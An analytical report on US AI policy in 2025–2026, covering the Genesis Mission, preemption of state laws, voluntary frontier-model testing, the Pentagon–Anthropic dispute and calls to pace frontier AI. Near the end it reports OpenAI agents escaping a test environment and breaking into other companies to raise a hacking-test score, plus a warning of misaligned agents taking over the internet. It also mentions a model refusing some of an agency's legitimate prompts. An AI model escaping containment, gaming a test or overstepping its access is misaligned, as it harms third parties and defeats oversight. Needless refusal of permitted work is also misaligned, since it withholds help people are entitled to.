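Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) on 24 November 2025. In the Federal Register text, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He justified it by citing a race for "global technology dominance", but did not name China, estimate how close any rival was, or mention AGI.

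The order tells the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime project, to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform would connect the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services, the government's scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. For example, an AI agent might propose a new battery material, simulate it on a supercomputer, have a robot make and test a sample, and use the result to choose the next material. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory are building a digital copy of their main fusion experiment. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

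The urgency is clearest in the deadlines, all of which run from the day Trump signed:

| Days | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 60 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 | Identify the computing power available |
| 120 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | Review the robotic laboratories |
| 270 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |

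The challenges had to span fields including biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. The deadlines are tight for a government department, but they are for lists, plans and a first demonstration, whereas in 1942 the government was already paying for Manhattan Project factories.

The order gives officials few new powers. The energy secretary runs the mission and can appoint a senior political official to manage it day-to-day, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The mission is subject to existing law and to whatever money Congress provides. Trump did not invoke the Defense Production Act, assign any DX priority ratings, or bring the frontier labs under government control. He also published the order, whereas wartime officials hid the Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress.

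Access to the platform is fairly restricted. Outside partners have to meet "the highest standards of vetting", follow rules on classified information, privacy and export controls, and sign agreements about data and intellectual property. But the order also provides for fellowships, student researchers and international collaboration, and it counts publications among the results that the energy secretary must report, so the platform is much more open than Groves's compartmentalisation allowed. The national laboratories have handled both open and classified research for decades, and Genesis mostly extends their practice to more data and more partners.

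Oversight is weaker because the order does not require an outside evaluator, and the energy secretary's required annual report on the platform's capabilities, partnerships and scientific results goes to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director. Congress can still ask questions when it votes on funding.

The order also has no rules for testing the AI itself. The precautions it requires cover cybersecurity, supply chains and who gets access, and "alignment" in the order means agreement with the administration's research priorities. The lack of testing rules is easier to defend for a model that predicts the properties of alloys than for agents that design and run biological experiments. Existing laboratory safety rules still apply to those experiments, but they were written for human researchers.

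### The awards of 2026

On 22 July 2026, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission and chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Fewer than 6% of the applications succeeded. If all the money went to those projects, they would get an average of about $18 million each.

This is a lot of money for science, but very little for a Manhattan Project. As a share of GDP, it is about 4% of what the wartime programme spent in one peak year. It is also less than 1% of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The government could not have competed with a frontier lab even if it had spent all the money on chips.

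The projects confirm that Genesis is about using AI. In a further round of awards, the Energy Department listed twelve projects from its Office of Science. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) names two of them, one on "interfacial separations", a problem in chemistry, and one on reasoning about what lies underground.

Genesis could still indirectly help someone build AGI. Better chips would speed up AI research, and methods for automating experiments might too. But these would be by-products, and American companies already have much larger budgets for both.

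The mission has also changed who gets public money. On the day of the July awards, Kratsios released a report urging the government to shift research funding from universities to individual scientists and "AI-ready" systems. Researchers have complained that the administration first cut other science programmes, forcing many of them to turn to subjects it favours. A crash programme always takes people from other work, and this one is setting back ordinary science without speeding up progress towards AGI.

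### Fewer federal rules and faster permits

Genesis came after a series of measures that affected the frontier labs more directly. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that, among other things, required AI developers to test their systems and report to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. The revocation removed a safety norm and an oversight norm, and Congress has not restored either by law.

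In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan called "Winning the Race". A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee lists its aims as faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan called for removing onerous regulations. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national-security risks. These recommendations have no legal force of their own, so agencies have to carry them out through orders, contracts and rules.

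On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. It directed agencies to look for ways to shorten environmental review and make federal land available. It relaxed the norm that the government studies a project's effects and hears objections before construction starts. The order is still in force, but it cannot repeal the environmental statutes, so opponents can still sue an agency that skips a legally required step.

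Faster permits were a small part of what Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted, and Helberg's example of what government and industry could do together. Faster permits probably do more for AGI than Genesis does, because the companies closest to building AGI are short of power and sites. Aschenbrenner wanted to relax environmental rules for a project with government security and Senate-confirmed leaders, but the companies have got the relaxed rules without having to accept either condition.

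### The attempt to override state laws

With few federal rules left, most binding rules came from the states. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, it requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the same companies.

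House Republicans tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. He wrote that the country was in a race "with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation". He argued that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups in particular. That concern is fair for some state laws, but California's law applies only to the largest developers, who can easily afford to comply.

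A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law only if it is a statute, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump's order therefore works through pressure and lawsuits:

- A Justice Department task force does nothing but challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" laws, and states that have them can lose part of their federal broadband money.
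- Other agencies consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law. The theory is that a state which makes a model alter a truthful answer is making the company deceive its customers.

The order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and state governments' use of AI.

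Federal pressure can weaken a state AI law without a court ruling, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 law would have made companies assess whether AI systems discriminated in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down. In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which mostly requires companies to tell people when AI has helped make a decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Businesses had opposed the original law since it passed, so the federal lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the change.

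The government did less well in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. xAI challenged the ban, and in August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Neither state's law seems likely to affect which country reaches AGI first.

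By late November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, and the FTC's policy statement was still a proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC maintains the commission has no power to override state law. Democrats will control the House from January, and the sponsors of the House's leading bill are rewriting it to let stricter state rules stand. For now, the oversight norm that Trump wanted to relax still applies to frontier labs but has weakened in Colorado.

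### Voluntary checks on frontier models

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at hacking to worry the Trump administration. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives had reportedly telephoned him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

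Trump signed the order on 2 June. Early drafts asked companies to give the government 90 days' access to their models before release, and the final version asks for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It is unclear whether the telephone calls caused the cut. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing.

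Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government develops classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and government jointly choose which partners get early access. A bank or water company might use early access to find and fix weaknesses in its software before criminals have a similar model.

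This adds a safety norm that the administration had shown little interest in, but it is narrow. The tests cover hacking, not alignment or loss of control, and because they are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. The timing is also too late for some of the worst risks. The 30 days are counted back from a release, but an intelligence explosion would begin when a lab used a model for its own research, perhaps months earlier. The order is in force, but it makes participation voluntary and expressly rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence.

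The companies made broader promises on 29 September, when six of them signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it commits them to internal controls, audits and board supervision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, including independent audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it does, companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

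Aschenbrenner expected the labs to join The Project "voluntarily", much as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Two years after his essay, they have made another set of commitments but are still competitors. Some of their leaders have since asked for binding rules, which Congress has not yet passed.

### "Super Intelligence" as official language

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a change of term. The order's definition supports that description, because it covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That means any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes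 predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set.

The government's website SI.gov nevertheless says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and "We intend to win it". The page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents Genesis as the flagship programme for science, involving 15 federal agencies. It also lists the data-centre order, a plan to export American chips and models to allies, and a competition for schoolchildren. It says the country should race because whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. This argument favours selling and using a great deal of AI, and is much closer to Chessen and Martell's case for widespread use than to Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive advantage.

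In the usual sense of the word, though, the same slogan means a race to build AI far more capable than any human. The ambiguity could be dangerous, because Beijing has to judge whether the United States is seeking dominance, and critics of a crash programme fear that a wrong answer could start a real race or provoke sabotage. Chinese analysts can presumably look up the definition, but they may wonder which meaning the president has in mind. On 4 December Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful", which sounds like a description of something more powerful than everyday software.

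The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order binds only the executive branch, and even there Giella found agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near real superintelligence.

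### The dispute over the comparison

Pippa Malmgren thinks Genesis deserves its comparison with the Manhattan Project. In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026), she argues that official science protects its orthodoxies and funding, and that Trump and Kratsios are taking control away from the experts who guard them. In one of her examples, most doctors ridiculed the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, so Barry Marshall drank a broth of the bacteria, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics.

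Marshall's story is a good argument for funding unconventional scientists, which fits Kratsios's wish to support individuals, but it is a poor argument for a Manhattan Project. Marshall needed a laboratory and the freedom to disagree, whereas Groves organised more than a hundred thousand people to apply physics that most experts already accepted. A programme that sets its challenges in advance and favours the administration's preferred subjects could easily create its own orthodoxies.

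Gibbons accepts that nuclear weapons and advanced AI share one important feature. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, while a released model does damage later, when any of its many users turns it to crime or attack. There is no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful capability for anyone to use and improve. She wants policy to give the government time to deal with these threats, and urging everyone to hurry takes that time away.

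In a *Financial Times* column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic in October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze argues that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is too comforting, because it brings to mind brilliant scientists with serious consciences working for a state that was fighting fascism. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and he dates the fear of human extinction to the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. If AI is as dangerous as some of its makers believe, the Manhattan Project is the wrong part of nuclear history to compare it with.

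He objects mainly to who is in charge. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy and began an era of government-funded research at large universities that the Trump administration now opposes. AI came out of companies that sold search and advertising. They first paid for it from their own cash and now rely increasingly on Wall Street, so executives with large conflicts of interest make the decisions. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, many people suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their companies from competition.

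Tooze is right about the money, as the size of the Genesis awards shows. But Aschenbrenner would agree with most of this description, and it was one of his reasons for wanting a government project. Genesis is not such a project, because it leaves the frontier labs in private hands. The government's main way to check their most dangerous models before release is a voluntary agreement.

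## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and its dispute with Anthropic

The White House has mostly asked AI companies for voluntary promises, but the Pentagon can demand more because it is their customer. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt new AI models faster and to stop accepting suppliers' limits on how the models were used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of its limits. The government then labelled the company a security risk, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

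### "Speed wins"

Hegseth set out the policy on 9 January in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the name Trump had given the Department of Defense by executive order. Hegseth focused on how quickly the armed forces put commercial models to use, and did not mention AGI, name China or estimate how close any rival was. Military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", he wrote, "and therefore speed wins". A race to AGI would end when somebody built it, but this race has no defined end, so it is unclear when the department would go back to peacetime methods.

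He ordered seven "pace-setting" projects. One uses AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models.

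In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth told officials to work on the basis that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and elsewhere in the memo he used related words to mean agreement between policies. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, which covers a later strategy for warships and Marine units, takes the phrase to mean the alignment of AI systems. On either reading, Hegseth was telling officials not to wait until everything was in order.

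This rule is sensible for much of the department's work. If a model sometimes makes mistakes when summarising maintenance records, a mechanic can check, and a year's delay would probably do more harm than the mistakes. But Hegseth applied the same rule to the kill chain, where a mistake can kill people before anyone checks, and he gave no evidence for how he weighed the risks. He wrote the rule for using models rather than training them, but Aschenbrenner's imagined commander, following it, would go ahead despite ambiguous test results.

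The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a debate in which both teams thought speed was crucial. One team argued that falling behind was the worst danger and that it was better to adopt an imperfect strategy now than to wait for a perfect one. The other doubted that rapid acceleration would make the country safer and feared escalation. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by whether the technology works. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's "mission impact". But he made the speed of deployment a focus of the monthly reports to his deputy and did not ask for a count of errors or accidents.

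### What officials can and cannot waive

Before a computer system runs on a military network, an official normally examines its security and signs an authorisation to operate, accepting whatever risk remains. Testers separately check whether it works in realistic conditions. Hegseth listed both steps among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to sharing data, awarding contracts and hiring. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can "waive non-statutory requirements".

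Some of this is ordinary good management. Hegseth wants each part of the department to accept the others' authorisations, so that the Army doesn't have to repeat the Air Force's examination of the same model. A second examination would add little unless the Army uses the model for something riskier.

The deadline for new models is harder to reconcile with careful testing. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He argued that newer models are "smarter and more robust", which is often true. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies test its security, give it prompts that mimic real work, and compare its answers with those of people. A month may be enough to test a model that drafts letters, but it is very little time to test one that helps to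 choose targets. Companies that use the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order could give the government a head start on testing, though the scheme's tests cover only hacking.

The board's power also seems to reach the Pentagon's ethical rules. The department's 2020 AI principles require that people be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use, and requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department's procedure for checking that new weapons comply with the laws of war also rests largely on its own directives. None of these rules is a statute, though Hegseth did not name any of them and waiving them would be a drastic step.

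The board cannot waive acts of Congress. Federal law requires realistic testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, and it requires every agency to protect its computer systems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires a court order for most electronic surveillance of people inside the United States, and the War Crimes Act makes grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions a crime. No department can waive the Constitution or treaties either, although they are not statutes, so soldiers who use AI must still distinguish civilians from combatants, and the Fourth Amendment still forbids unreasonable searches.

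But these laws leave a large gap. The testing law covers expensive weapons programmes, and a new version of a commercial language model is not normally one. No statute bans weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Until then, a supplier's terms could forbid uses that the law allowed. The Pentagon's own policies could also forbid such uses, but a board can now waive those policies. Together, these changes might leave the law as the only limit.

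### Anthropic's two limits and the government's deadline

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

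These limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once the department had installed a model, the company could not change it or shut it off. If officers had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out.

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to study the movements of millions of people, but an AI model could turn the records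 into a profile of each person, and every step might be legal.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government put defence orders first, but it is unclear whether it also lets the government rewrite a supplier's terms, and Hegseth never tried to use it that way.

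Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Those terms would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their contracts.

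The Pentagon gave its official reasons afterwards. Michael's four-page case against Anthropic is dated 2 March, and Hegseth made his formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The supply-chain-risk label more often goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

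### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
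| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

The war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's post, strongly influenced the D.C. Circuit's April decision not to stay the designation. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. MeriTalk reported that the early rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

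In August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After the company showed that it had no such access, the government argued that a future version of Claude might arrive already "poisoned". Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, a claim Michael had based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

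Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Under the law, he could exclude a supplier only from certain national-security systems, and only after deciding in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The government's records did not show which alternatives he had considered. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

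Her finding that Hegseth acted because of Anthropic's public statements is less certain than her findings about the statute. He had threatened the designation if the company refused his terms by a fixed date, and he imposed it when the company refused. This sequence is equally consistent with punishing Anthropic for its contract position and punishing it for its speech. But neither motive would make Anthropic a saboteur, and Michael's friendly email of 4 March is hard to explain if he thought the company might be one.

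The appeals court accepted much of the Pentagon's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk in its own systems and those of its contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had both stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

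The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, since "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. The courts also disagreed about whether the Constitution had been violated, and the majority found that it had not.

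The majority's reasoning is in tension with the January strategy. If unpredictable AI models endanger national security, they do so no matter who supplies them, yet Hegseth had told his officials to accept imperfect alignment and move faster. Testing each new model thoroughly before using it is the best protection against a poisoned update, but he had called testing a blocker and set a 30-day target.

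The Pentagon's strategy stressed urgency, and Hegseth also cited urgent national-security grounds when he banned Anthropic with immediate effect. The company says he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Yet the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Government lawyers can fairly say that nobody can replace important software overnight during a war, but the Pentagon could have emailed Anthropic before the announcement without delaying the ban.

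### Where matters stood in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

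Under the rulings so far, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but cannot order those contractors to end their other dealings with Anthropic. A win for Anthropic might come too late to recover its military business. In September, officials expected to have moved all classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

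On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that extends the policy behind the dispute beyond the Pentagon. It requires national-security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Even if Anthropic gets the designation overturned, a company that insists on similar limits can expect to lose these contracts.

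### Who should set the limits

The government argues that letting Anthropic forbid lawful military uses of its AI is undemocratic, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The government also argues that if one supplier can forbid two lawful uses, another can forbid ten, and the armed forces would have to plan around the opinions of a few companies.

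Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. No commander under missile attack should have to do that. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but the case shows that a supplier's precautions can get in the way of legitimate public work.

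According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, namely mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate "without human involvement". If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely constrained the military. Unlike his statement, they would also have protected Americans if a later secretary took a different view.

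Anthropic answered that it accepted the government's right to make military decisions, had never objected to a particular operation, and was stating what its product could safely do. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Many people with no stake in the company supported it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The docket shows one brief from outside the government supporting the Pentagon, filed by a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. Associations of government contractors feared that their members could be treated the same way as Anthropic.

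The democratic argument justifies the government in buying AI from another supplier, but not in calling a domestic company a potential saboteur because the two sides could not agree on terms. Anthropic has the better case on whether the law lags behind the technology, but the government is right that a company should not set the missing rules for long. Congress could write both limits into law, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" would then include them.

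### Whether state control gives a sounder chain of command

Aschenbrenner wanted superintelligence under a chain of command backed by courts and generals, rather than under the chief executive of a start-up. The dispute supports his worry about leaving it to companies, because Anthropic's limits depended on how much its leaders were willing to lose, and a rival without the same scruples could take its place. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

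But the government's chain of command was also disorderly. The president and the defence secretary announced the punishment on social media before officials had written down the reasons. Michael was negotiating a contract with the company while calling it a national-security threat, and he was also in charge of the board that waives safeguards. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, although its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared the company an unacceptable risk. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) presents the episode as a sign of division within the administration.

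Removing the limits from a contract does not give officials full control of a model. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano see the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial models as a shift in decision-making authority. An officer who relies on a model's advice also relies on how the company trained it, whatever the contract allows. A government project could train its own models, but a few officials would then have that influence, and no outside company could refuse to supply them with models.

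The courts provided a check, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but an uneven one. Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon. There was a case only because Anthropic was an independent company with its own lawyers, other customers and the freedom to speak publicly. The Project would have absorbed any such company. A Project employee who objected to the same two uses could complain to a superior, but would probably have no contract to enforce and no lawful way to tell the public.

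## Proposals of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In 2026, many employees of private AI companies publicly asked for a way to slow AI down, something staff of The Project probably could not do. Aschenbrenner believed that AI might soon take over AI research and had concluded that the United States must reach that point first. The employees shared his belief but concluded that people needed more time.

### The July letter

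On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By September it had 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement says that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

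They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. These tools might include a way to check what a data centre's chips are doing, because companies or countries that do not trust each other would struggle to agree on a limit without one.

The signatories did not name China, but they wrote that every company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, which applies to the Chinese and American governments as well as to competing labs. They saw competition as the obstacle to stopping, although the US-China commission had treated it as the reason to race. In a comment beside his signature, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own lab, said that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". Leo Gao of OpenAI, another signatory,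 compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

A recent accident gave the letter some of its force. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman paused OpenAI's model training in response. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

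### Amodei's call in September

Calls for a slowdown became more urgent within weeks. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the uproar that followed. Amodei published his own call for a slowdown that weekend.

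In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for delay. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, he thought that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the whole internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These timescales are shorter than most of those in Aschenbrenner's essay.

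He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Companies give outside evaluators inside their labs roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei warned that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is presumably one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

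Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when other people called for a pause. Models then could not coherently deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the problem. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment.

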